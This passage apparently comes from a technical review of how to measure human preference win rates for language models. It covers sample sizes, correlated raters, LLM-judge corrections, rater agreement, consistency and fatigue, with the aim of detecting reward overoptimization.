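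If 20 raters make 50 judgments each and ρ = 0.02, even this small correlation means that the raters' personal win rates have a standard deviation of about 7 points. The design effect is 1.98, so the 1,000 judgments carry about as much information as 505 independent ones, and the noise floor rises from 5.1 points to 7.2.

Each additional judgment from the same 20 people helps less than the one before. However many they make, their judgments are never worth more than 20/0.02 = 1,000 independent ones, so this panel's noise floor can't fall below 5.1 points. The team has to recruit more raters to get below that limit.

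Lee checked for correlated votes and found almost no effect, but grouped the votes by prompt. Arena prompts almost never repeated, so this check could detect little correlation, and it didn't test whether repeated votes by one person were correlated. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated test questions that came in related groups. Allowing for the groups made standard errors 1.4 to 2.1 times as large as the simple formula gives, so reaching the same precision would take about 2 to 4.4 times as much data. The effect of repeated votes by the same rater could be larger or smaller.

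*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes software that resamples such groups whole. For a human panel, this means drawing raters at random with replacement, keeping all the judgments of each rater drawn, and recalculating the win rate. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the win rate depends on who was on the panel. This works only if the team records which rater made each judgment.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

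Suppose a team saves ten checkpoints during training, compares each with a baseline using 300 human judgments per checkpoint, and reports the best one. If all ten are as good as the baseline, each win rate has a standard error of 2.9 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best checkpoint's win rate will on average be about 4.4 points above 50%. In about 22% of such experiments, at least one checkpoint will appear significantly better than the baseline.

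This is overoptimization on a small scale, with the panel's win rate as the imperfect target. The team has done best-of-10 selection on the win rate's random errors.

The same effect can make quality appear to rise and then fall. If the team plots its ten equally good checkpoints and treats the highest-scoring one as the peak, the other nine will average about 5 points lower. A researcher looking for overoptimization could easily mistake that gap for a decline.

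The false gain is smaller when the checkpoints really differ. If their true margins vary as much as the sampling error does, about half of the winner's apparent lead is real. Using the same prompts and baseline answers for every checkpoint can also reduce the false gain, because all ten then share some of the errors.

The reliable way to avoid an inflated win rate is to choose the checkpoint with one set of judgments and measure it with a new set, large enough to detect the margin in question. Stricter significance thresholds reduce false positives but don't correct the winner's inflated win rate. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes, uncorrected tests between four equally good models found at least one false difference 19% of the time. A Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows, reduced that to 4%.

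### Ties

The formula for n counts only decisive judgments, and close comparisons produce more ties. The median tie rate was 11.4% across the Arena pairs that Lee studied, but 21.1% among the near-tied pairs. If a fifth of judgments are ties, a team needs about 1,310 comparisons to get 1,050 decisive ones.

Dropping ties also makes the margin look larger. Suppose raters choose the new model 44% of the time, choose the old model 36% of the time, and call the remaining 20% ties. The new model's win rate is 55% without the ties and 54% if each tie counts as half a win. The two figures provide almost the same evidence, because counting ties as half also reduces the random variation. A reader who compares one team's 55% with another team's 54% may see a difference that comes only from how the ties were counted.

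Forcing raters to choose is worse than either. If people who see no difference pick at random, the margin is still 4 points, but their random picks add variation, so the team needs about 1,640 comparisons instead of 1,310.

### Showing that quality did not fall

Teams that claim to have prevented overoptimization often need to show no decline, which a result of "no significant loss" can't do. If a method truly lowers the win rate to 47%, a panel with 300 judgments will find no significant difference about 82% of the time. Lee gives the same warning about inconclusive evaluations in general.

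If those 300 judgments give a win rate of 49%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 55%. The data are compatible with a true win rate more than 6 points below 50%.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that nothing changed. The team decides in advance what difference it would consider negligible, such as 3 points. It then claims equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 47% and 53%. This amounts to two separate tests at the 5% level, one ruling out a loss of 3 points and one ruling out a gain of 3 points. If the models are truly equal, a 90% chance of passing both requires

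n ≈ (1.645 + 1.645)² / (4 × 0.03²) ≈ 3,000

With that many judgments, the interval extends 1.5 points in each direction, so the measured win rate must land within 1.5 points of 50%.

A team that only wants to rule out a loss can skip the second test and use about 2,400 judgments. But if the new model is truly 1 point worse, ruling out a 3-point loss takes about 5,400, because the true loss is only 2 points from the limit. Rater mistakes also raise the numbers. If the 3-point limit refers to true quality and raters agree 73% of the time, the full equivalence test needs about 6,500 judgments.

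The limit also applies to only one comparison. If a team shows that each of four successive checkpoints is within 3 points of the one before it, the last could still be about 9 points worse than the first. The team needs to compare the last checkpoint directly with the best earlier one.

### Bias at any sample size

A larger panel can be more likely to reach the wrong conclusion, because a bias that raters share doesn't average out. Suppose two models are equally good, but raters prefer one 52% of the time because of its formatting. The difference will be statistically significant about 11% of the time with 300 judgments and about 98% of the time with 10,000.

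Accurate raters can still have a large bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge with accuracy r can misstate a model's score by as much as 1 − r. They focus mainly on LLM judges but note that their analysis also covers crowdworkers used in place of experts. Raters who are right 84% of the time could therefore give one of two equal models a 66% win rate if all their mistakes favored it. If their mistakes were evenly divided, the win rate would be 50%. The raters are equally accurate in both cases, so a team can't tell how biased its panel is from overall accuracy alone.

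A team therefore needs separate evidence about bias, such as an experiment that changes only the formatting. If that evidence shows only that the bias is below 3 points, bias alone could explain a measured gain of almost 3 points. The team can conclude that either model is better only if the measured margin exceeds 3 points plus the usual allowance for random error.

### Adding an LLM judge's labels

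An LLM judge can label thousands of pairs cheaply, but collecting more labels doesn't reduce its bias. Chen and colleagues compared two LLM judges with human votes on three Arena pairings of Claude Opus 4 with other models, where human win rates were between 45% and 52%. For some pairings, confidence intervals built from a judge's labels alone missed the human win rate in all 1,000 trials.

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. In its simplest form:

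estimate = judge's win rate on pairs without human labels + (human win rate − judge's win rate) on pairs with both

Suppose an LLM judge gives the new model a win rate of 58% on 20,000 pairs. On another 1,000 pairs, the model's win rate is 52% when people judge and 57% when the LLM does. The LLM's figure is about 5 points too high, so subtracting 5 from 58 gives an estimate of 53%.

The correction has its own sampling error, which depends on how well the judge predicts individual human choices. In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) show that if judge labels are plentiful and the method weights them optimally, the share of human labels saved equals the square of the correlation between the judge and the humans. On Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4 as the judge saved 12.2% of human labels. The largest saving, 24.8%, came from a small reward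 model that they fine-tuned on human votes about other models. That saving would lower the noise floor for 1,000 human judgments from 5.1 points to about 4.4.

Newer judges don't necessarily save more human labels. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2's labels matched human preferences 68.34% of the time. If each side wins about half of the comparisons, that implies a correlation of 0.37 and a saving of about 13%. The saving depends on the weight given to the judge's labels. With the simple formula above, which gives them full weight, a study would need about 27% more human labels than if it ignored the judge.

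Human inconsistency also limits how many human labels an automated judge can save. If raters agree only 73% of the time because they make independent mistakes, even a judge that always identified the better answer would match a given rater only 84% of the time and save at most 46% of the human labels. Separately, Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing the judge's bias can reduce the human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

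In the trials by Chen and colleagues, a weighted version of the method corrected the judge's bias, and its 90% intervals contained the human win rate about as often as they should. But those intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. Each trial used only about 50 human labels, which alone would give an interval about 23 points wide, so the method did not make the result more precise.

The judge's accuracy also depends on which models it compares. Averaged over the two possible winners, GPT-5.2 was right about 73% of the time on one pairing and 57% on another, compared with 50% for guessing. A team therefore has to check the judge against people on the optimized policy's own answers. Sargent and colleagues extend the method to platforms that choose each comparison based on earlier votes. They prove that reliable rankings still require some randomly chosen human comparisons unless the judge is perfect.

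Even when prediction-powered inference works as intended, it estimates the win rate that the human panel would report with unlimited judgments. If the panel prefers padded answers, the corrected estimate will reflect that preference.

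## How often raters agree with each other and with themselves

The number of judgments a panel needs depends on how often its raters agree, which varies widely with the answers they compare. Raters who agree on 19 out of 20 pairs in one evaluation may agree only slightly more often than chance in another.

### Easy pairs and close pairs

Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement throughout their summarization project. On pairs of summaries from a model that had not yet been trained on human preferences, labelers agreed with researchers 77% (±2) of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% (±4) of the time. The difference may be due to chance. The researchers had also explained their own choices to the labelers during training, kept only labelers who agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest.

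The researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when they compared a model's summary with a human-written one, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same policy trained by reinforcement learning. Agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons.

The 65% figure is the most relevant to overoptimization. Two summaries from one policy share its style, usual length and habits, so raters have only small differences to judge by. The same is largely true when they compare two checkpoints from one training run, or two policies that started from the same model and trained against the same reward model. If all disagreement comes from independent mistakes, a panel with 65% agreement needs about 50% more judgments than one with 73%.

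The match isn't exact, because the researchers compared summaries sampled at a setting that makes a policy's output more varied. At a lower setting, the summaries might have been even harder to tell apart. Raters probably agree least near the peak in quality, since almost anyone would reject the text that severe overoptimization produces.

In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) describe how 22 people judged two pairs of summaries from the project's data. The vote was 11 to 11 on two summaries of a post about a road trip, and 22 to 0 on two summaries of a post about dating a married man. Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement depends heavily on how much the two summaries differ in quality.

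A high agreement rate may therefore mean only that the pairs were easy. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) had six graduate students compare models' answers to coding problems. The students agreed 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80, but the team had picked easier comparisons, filtering them by length and by whether LLM judges agreed on them. Agreement was lower on a small set with longer answers.

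*How Far Can Camels Go* (2023) reports an agreement score of 0.72 on 119 comparisons, some of them between a 65-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter one. The score gives half credit when only one of two raters calls a tie. The paper warns that with this much noise, earlier evaluations using few examples may have been unreliable.

### Split votes in preference datasets

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets built mainly from real users' requests. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer in about 12,000 pairs, and the researchers inferred preferences from the scores. They counted a pair as split if raters favored different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference.

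By that definition, raters split on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Some raters strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

One dissenter out of four is enough to split a pair, so with a 39% split rate, two raters agree more than 61% of the time on average. Four independent raters who each find the better answer 84% of the time will fail to be unanimous on about half of all pairs. Ordinary mistakes could therefore explain the 39% rate, which alone is little evidence of why people disagree.

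To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues read samples of the split pairs and assigned one or more reasons to each. The most common were:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotator mistakes. The classification was only moderately reliable, with a kappa of just under 0.6 among the three researchers who tested it. It also identifies how the answers differed, but doesn't show that each rater has a lasting preference about that difference. Someone with no settled view on length might choose the longer answer today and the shorter one next week. Researchers have to ask the same person again to find out whether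 a preference lasts.

### The same person, asked again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes one of the few tests of whether raters agree with themselves when comparing pairs of chatbot answers. Participants compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. In each pair, only one answer used personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

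| First judgment | Same answer preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

The conditions favored consistency, because participants only had to say which answer they would rather receive and the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. If each person has a settled preference on every pair and is equally likely to report it correctly each time, 68% consistency means they report it correctly about 80% of the time. For slight preferences, the figure is about 71%. Both figures may be a little low, because the study counted a move to "about the same" as a change, although it is milder than a reversal.

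With only 29 slight preferences, the 95% confidence interval for their consistency runs from about 41% to 77%, and the difference between slight and strong preferences could be chance. The researchers still used only the strong preferences to develop and test their reward model. An evaluator comparing two similar policies can't easily discard slight preferences, because they may be most of what the raters report. If overoptimization has made answers only a little worse, the evidence will be among those slight preferences.

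In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same people judge the same answers in two ways. Thirty-three annotators in a graduate computer science course judged 720 pairs of answers, with two people per pair. In one task, they chose the better answer or said they had no preference. In the other, they rated each answer separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred a choice from the ratings.

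When choosing directly, two annotators agreed 59% of the time. A single annotator's choices in the two tasks matched 60% of the time, so changing the form of the question changed the answer nearly as often as changing the annotator did. Outright reversals, however, were less common for one annotator (12%) than between two (19%).

Dsouza and Kovatchev found that most pairs that caused strong disagreement in one task did not in the other. If those disagreements came from lasting differences in taste, the same pairs should have divided people both times. The researchers suggest that the two tasks measure related but different things. Since nobody repeated the same task, ordinary inconsistency could also explain the result.

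### Mistakes, tastes and missing preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many responses in preference datasets don't express a preference. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway.

They looked for the same behavior in two datasets with 100-point ratings. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. When one person had rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

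Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 PRISM cases in which a rater had scored an identical exchange twice and given it different scores. They judged that 25 of the exchanges, such as routine greetings, offered nothing to have a preference about. They classified another 14 cases as preferences that people had put together on the spot. Only one looked like a real but unsettled view. Because they selected only cases where the scores differed, the counts show the kinds of inconsistency but not how often raters are inconsistent.

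Inconsistency also affected the combined labels in PluriHarms, where removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Removing the same number of raters at random would also have reversed some verdicts, because a few votes can change a close result. But the less consistent raters also saw less harm on average, so their errors did not simply cancel out. The scale may partly explain this pattern, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

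These results come from ratings of single items, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be easier. They also consider whether the raters were just careless, but inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

Other researchers treat disagreement as information about real differences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that ignoring variation among raters can bias a reward model and produce a policy that suits its intended users poorly. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of Malaysia's independence date. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, so an annotator could reasonably accept either year.

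Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts on locally sensitive topics. Three people reviewed each prompt's three answers and could accept as many as they liked. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more people. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the other accepted answers.

That percentage is weaker evidence of real differences than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have met the same test. The reasons participants wrote for their choices are better evidence. The study also points to another source of disagreement, which is that a person who finds both answers acceptable but has to pick one may choose almost arbitrarily, without making a mistake or having a strong preference.

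A win rate means something different under each of these explanations:

- If disagreement comes from independent mistakes, the win rate understates the true margin.
- If people have no preference and react to wording or layout, the win rate may measure those features instead of quality.
- If people have different tastes, the win rate is accurate for the panel but may not apply to anyone else.

The last case can make a gain appear or disappear even when no rater makes a mistake. Suppose a new policy writes longer answers. Readers who like detail prefer its answers 70% of the time, and readers who like brevity prefer them 40% of the time. A panel split evenly between the two groups gives a win rate of 55%. If a third of the panel likes detail and the rest like brevity, the win rate is 50%.

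### Separating mistakes from tastes

A team can estimate how much each contributes by showing some pairs to several people and again to the same people. Let A be the agreement rate between raters and C their test-retest consistency on the same pairs. Suppose each rater has a settled preference on every pair and misreports it at random at the same rate. If t is the share of pairs on which two raters' settled preferences match, then

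2A − 1 = (2t − 1)(2C − 1)

When C is no higher than A, random misreporting explains all the disagreement. When C is 100%, taste explains all of it. The following figures assume that raters agree with each other 73% of the time:

| Test-retest consistency | Pairs on which settled preferences match | Share of the margin that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 100% | 68% |
| 80% | 88% | 77% |
| 90% | 79% | 89% |
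| 100% | 73% | 100% |

The last column compares the measured margin with the margin that the raters' settled preferences would give. At 90% consistency, misreporting shrinks the margin by only 11%. An evaluator who knew only the agreement rate and blamed all disagreement on mistakes would assume the margin had shrunk by 32%.

Both rates have to come from the same raters and pairs. Combining the summarization project's 73% agreement with the 68% consistency in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would mean that settled preferences matched on an impossible 114% of pairs. The method also counts any repeated habit as a preference. Someone who always picks the answer on the left will look perfectly consistent unless the team swaps the sides for the second showing. Remembering the first choice also inflates measured consistency, and real changes in a rater's standards between showings lower it.

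### Three votes on each pair

Stiennon and colleagues found that a single labeler matched a researcher's choice 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three labelers matched it 77% of the time. If the labelers made independent mistakes at the rate implied by their own agreement, the majority choice would be expected to match about 78% of the time.

Despite this close match, the disagreements may reflect real differences in preference rather than mistakes. The calculation would be the same if about 83% of people truly preferred one summary in each pair and the rest truly preferred the other. A majority vote would then hide the minority's preference rather than correct an error.

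Majority votes also change what a win rate measures. If 55% of readers prefer the new model's answer on every pair, individual votes give it a win rate of 55%. Taking the majority of three votes on each pair raises the win rate to 57%, and taking the majority of nine raises it to 62%, even though readers' preferences are the same. A team that collects several votes per pair should therefore also report the win rate for individual votes, so that others can compare its result with an evaluation that used one vote per pair.

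### Giving raters specific questions

In *LMUNIT*, Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024) tested whether more guidance would reduce disagreement. Fifteen experienced annotators, in three groups, compared answers to 20 queries. One group only chose the answer they preferred. Before choosing, the second group scored each answer against general quality criteria, and the third answered four to eight questions specific to each query, such as whether an answer covered a particular point. Four experienced annotators had written these questions to check that answers were accurate and supported by the source documents.

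| Group | Average share siding with the majority | Two raters agreeing | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 71% | 54% | 0.04 |
| General criteria | 80% | 67% | 0.32 |
| Specific questions | 86% | 77% | 0.52 |

The first column of percentages, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues call "agreement", isn't comparable with the summarization project's 72%. Their counts of unanimous and closely divided queries are consistent with five raters per group and with each percentage being the average share of raters on the majority side. Five raters choosing at random between two options would average 69% by that measure. The second column, calculated from the same counts, gives the usual agreement rate. Raters in the free-choice group agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

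The improvement is large, but 20 queries and about five people per group are too few to measure it precisely. The annotators chose the answer that passed more of the checklist questions 89% of the time, so some of the extra agreement came from giving everyone the same checklist. If the checklist had rewarded length, the annotators might have agreed just as often on the longer answer.

Clear criteria also appear to have helped in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026). Three annotators compared 100 pairs on four specified dimensions, choosing among four labels, two of them ties. All three gave the same label to 70 pairs, and kappa was 0.71. The paper concludes that such comparisons can be decided objectively. That may be true for the dimensions it used, but many differences between chatbot answers, such as tone, are harder to reduce to rules.

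Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly every item gets the same label. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator approved all 200 pairs of test materials and another approved 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0 because chance would produce the same rate of agreement. When people compare two models, randomizing the sides and recording which side they chose largely avoids this problem.

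### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement in the summarization project was highest after raters discussed their judgments, and some of the increase probably came from better judgments. If one rater points out an invented fact that another missed, the other can correct their judgment. But people also give way to confident or senior colleagues, and the 95% figure doesn't show how much of the increase came from each. Once raters have discussed a pair, their judgments are no longer independent, so the usual estimate of accuracy from agreement doesn't apply.

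Removing raters who disagree with others doesn't reliably improve accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out labels from raters with poorer agreement did not make their reward model more accurate. They also found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but still better to include than to omit.

Gooding and Mansoor tested selecting comparisons instead of raters. They trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons from the summarization data: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a representative mix, and a random sample. The low-agreement set produced the least accurate model by a clear margin, but the mix produced a more accurate model than the high-agreement set.

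The choice of training pairs also affected which qualities the reward models' scores reflected. Gooding and Mansoor measured the rank correlation between these scores and expert ratings of news summaries, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The model trained on high-agreement pairs had correlations of 0.75 for factual consistency and 0.51 for relevance, while the model trained on the mix had correlations of 0.35 and 0.74. There was only one model for each set, so the exact numbers may not be repeatable, but they suggest that a panel checked only on high-agreement pairs could spot some kinds of decline well and others poorly.

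An LLM judge described in *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) is an extreme case of consistency without accuracy. The judge marked passages in AI-generated stories in five African languages and assigned each passage a category. Across repeated runs, its category labels agreed 87.5% of the time on average, far more often than the human annotators agreed with each other. But its markings scored only 0.08 out of 1 for Hausa when they had to match the human ones exactly. Exact matching is a harsh test, but more lenient scoring still gave only 0.20 to 0.46, well below the judge's agreement with itself.

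An average can be highly repeatable even when individual raters aren't. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers. The researchers repeatedly split the judgments into random halves and calculated the overall preferences in each. The reliability between halves was about 0.97, where 1 is perfect. They take this as evidence that the overall preference is reproducible, but not as a ceiling on human performance. This measure can't detect a bias that raters share, because both halves would contain it.

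Measuring raters' accuracy requires some answers whose quality is known independently of their scores. *Play Favorites* (2025) deliberately damaged some answers and checked that raters gave them low scores. It also compared the raters' scores on 210 items with those of a more highly trained team, and reported that all three raters of an item agreed 81% of the time. A team looking for overoptimization could adapt the first check by adding padding or unsupported claims to good answers and showing raters both versions. The damage would have to be subtle, since raters who notice an obvious flaw may still miss the small ones that separate two similar policies.

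## What happens to judgments as raters tire or drift

An agreement rate averages over all of a panel's judgments, so it can hide changes over time. Raters may tire during a session, and their standards may drift over several weeks. If a panel judges checkpoints in training order, a change in the raters can be mistaken for a change in the model.

### Three annotators over ten weeks

One of the most detailed records of such a change comes from sentiment labeling, a simpler task than comparing answers. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students, all native Setswana speakers, each label the same 3,565 tweets. After a training round, the students worked through seven batches of 500 in order, and software recorded the time of each label.

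| Measure | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.92 (batch 1) | 0.60 (batch 7) |
| Average run of identical labels | 1.4–1.5 (training) | 1.7–1.9 (batches 6 and 7) |
| Median time between labels | about 20 seconds (training) | under 9 seconds (batch 6) |

With five labels to choose from, this fall in kappa means that two students went from agreeing on about 94% of tweets to about 68%. Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that the students became less engaged. They interpret the longer runs, which were clearest for two of the three students, as a sign of labeling with little thought.

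Changes in the tweets being labeled could also explain the longer runs. If labels came in random order in the dataset's overall proportions, the average run would be about 1.6 labels. In a batch that was 50% neutral, 40% negative and 10% positive, it would be about 1.7, even if the annotator paid perfect attention. The researchers found that neither tweet length nor the mix of languages explained the disagreement. Relabeling early tweets late in the project would have been a more direct test, but nobody did this.

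Habit is also hard to separate from fatigue. People speed up with practice, and *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) reports that most of this speedup happens in roughly the first 25 tweets. The Setswana students sped up most between batches 1 and 2, when kappa was stable. Kappa fell most steeply between batches 4 and 5, from 0.82 to 0.64, after their speed had leveled off.

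Batch 5 also coincided with university deadlines, and the students spread later batches over more days. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labeled within a minute of each other, but 0.65 for tweets they labeled more than a day apart. The researchers therefore recommend short labeling windows. However, the students labeled 901 tweets within a minute of each other, so they were working through them at the same time and might have influenced each other even though the software hid their labels. Those tweets may also have come mostly from the early batches, which had higher agreement anyway.

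### Direct evidence from comparisons

Few studies follow people through a session of comparing answers. Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, reports one of the few measures of fatigue on this task. Fifteen professional annotators worked in three groups of five, each with a different way of recording preferences:

| Format | Quality loss per hour | Time per example |
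|---|---|---|
| Choose one answer | 0.08 | 45 seconds |
| Five-point scale | 0.06 | 53 seconds |
| Sliders for support and opposition | 0.03 | 38 seconds |

If 0.08 means a loss of 8 percentage points of accuracy per hour, a rater who started at 84% would be down to 60% after three hours. But Du doesn't define the quality measure, so the figure may mean something else, and Du gives no error margins. With five people per group, one annotator who tired easily could also account for much of the difference between formats, one of which, the sliders, is Du's own proposal.

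*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) gave seven students a week to judge 60 pairs of short stories. Their pace stayed stable, and the researchers took this as a sign that fatigue was not a serious problem. But three students reported fatigue. One of them thought it would have changed their choices, and two said "maybe." Two readers agreed on only 54% of judgments, but fatigue may not be the reason, since the stories were similar in quality and tastes differ. A steady pace is weak evidence of steady quality, because speed and agreement changed at different times in the Setswana study.

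These studies did not vary answer length, so they cannot show whether long answers tire raters sooner, as might be expected. They do show how much time reading can add. Raters in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) spent about 57 seconds of active time on each judgment of a chatbot answer, while the median story pair took 5.2 minutes. At those speeds, the 1,050 judgments needed to detect a 5-point margin would take about 17 hours for chatbot answers and 91 hours for stories.

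### Indirect evidence from other repetitive work

In research on other tasks, quality didn't always fall with time. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analyzed about nine million crowdsourced annotations of images. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy between the start and end of their time on the job rose from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking question-and-answer pairs and fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing images.

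Those workers could stop whenever they liked, and most of the questions had clear answers. Hata and colleagues also tracked accuracy over each worker's whole time on the job, which often spanned weeks. If workers tired during every sitting and recovered before the next, the long-term average could still look steady.

Medical screening gives better evidence about single sessions. Laboratory studies since the 1940s have found that people watching for rare signals often miss more of them after about half an hour. But in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) found that 360 experts, who read mammograms from more than a million women and chose their own breaks, caught about the same share of cancers over the course of 200 cases.

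The experts' standards did shift, however. They called back 4.7% of women for more tests at the start of a session and 3.2% by the 200th case, and a break of 20 minutes or more partly reset the rate. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute the drop to the experts wanting more evidence before calling someone back, not to a change in their ability to spot cancer. A rater comparing answers might similarly become less willing to count small flaws as a session goes on, and so report more ties.

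Discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people repeatedly choose between described options, are closer in form to comparing answers. *Discrete choice experiments*, a guide for researchers, describes some evidence that random error and dropout rise as the number of choices approaches 20 or more. The first few choices can be noisy too. In *Balancing the rota*, nurses made 12 choices between shift patterns. Their dislike of losing whole weekends off grew stronger as they went, while their views on pay and night work stayed comparatively stable. The researchers could not tell whether the nurses were tiring, working out what they wanted, or answering strategically.

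Earlier items can affect later judgments even when raters aren't tired. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 workers scored the same five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. Scores for different items were closer together at the start of the sequence, perhaps because workers were saving extreme scores for later. Comparing two answers side by side gives a rater an immediate point of reference, but the previous pair could still influence the choice.

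### Random lapses and shortcuts

The effect of fatigue on a win rate depends on what tired raters do instead of reading carefully. Suppose they stop reading carefully on a share s of judgments, spread evenly across pairs, and the new model wins a share q of those judgments. Then

measured win rate = (1 − s) × careful win rate + s × q

In the following examples, s is 20%. Raters who choose at random pick the new model half the time, so q is 50%. If raters instead choose the longer answer, and the new model writes the longer answer in 70% of pairs, q is 70%.

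| Win rate with careful reading | 20% coin flips | 20% follow length |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 54% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 54% |
| 47% | 47.6% | 51.6% |

If tired raters guess at random on a fifth of comparisons, every margin shrinks by a fifth, and detecting what would have been a 5-point margin takes about 1,640 judgments instead of 1,050. Random guessing doesn't create a preference between two equally good models, but choosing by length does, and it also turns a 3-point loss into an apparent gain of 1.6 points.

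Raters who always choose the first answer do less harm if the team randomizes which model comes first. Each model then benefits equally, so the habit affects the average win rate in the same way as choosing at random. Randomizing the order doesn't correct for raters who choose the longer answer, because an answer's length doesn't depend on its position.

Agreement rates barely distinguish raters who guess at random from raters who pick the longer answer. Suppose two careful raters agree on 73% of pairs, and each then stops reading on a random 20% of them. If they flip a coin on the pairs they don't read, agreement falls to about 65%. If they pick the longer answer instead, it falls to about 67%, assuming careful raters favor longer and shorter answers equally often.

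Stress or mood could also push judgments in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that distressed raters may favor answers that offer immediate emotional validation. In one of their illustrations, a 15-point shift in 20% of judgments moves the overall preference by 3 points, and collecting more judgments does not reduce that shift. They present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that direct evidence about preference raters is limited.

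A change in raters can look like overoptimization or hide it. Suppose careful raters would prefer each of two checkpoints to the reference answers 60% of the time. The raters are fresh when they judge the first checkpoint, but by the second they are tired and 20% of their judgments are random. The win rate falls from 60% to 58%, although quality hasn't changed. If the tired raters instead choose the longer answer in that 20% of judgments, and the second checkpoint writes the longer answer in 70% of pairs, its win rate rises to 62%, which could hide a real decline in quality.

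### Catching inattention

Teams often include attention checks, which are questions with an obvious or specified answer. Failure rates vary widely. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) excluded 4 of 424 people for failing them, but had recruited from a pool of experienced, pre-qualified workers. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey on AI regulation, about 39% failed a more demanding check.

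Failing an attention check doesn't mean that someone answered everything at random. In the regulation survey, preferences were only slightly stronger among people who passed. If everyone who failed had answered at random, preferences in the whole sample would have been about 40% weaker than among those who passed. The small difference suggests that inattention added some noise and little bias, but these respondents were choosing between policies and had no long answers to skim.

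Checks can also miss raters who take shortcuts. If the obviously bad answer is the shorter one, a rater who always picks the longer answer will pass. A better check would pair a short, correct answer with a longer one that is clearly wrong.

Asking raters for a written reason is not a reliable check. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare chatbot answers and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, the justification page secretly showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and their explanations were similar in length and timing to genuine ones. The result shows that people can write a plausible reason for a choice they did not make, but not that they chose carelessly, because the swaps came after the choice.

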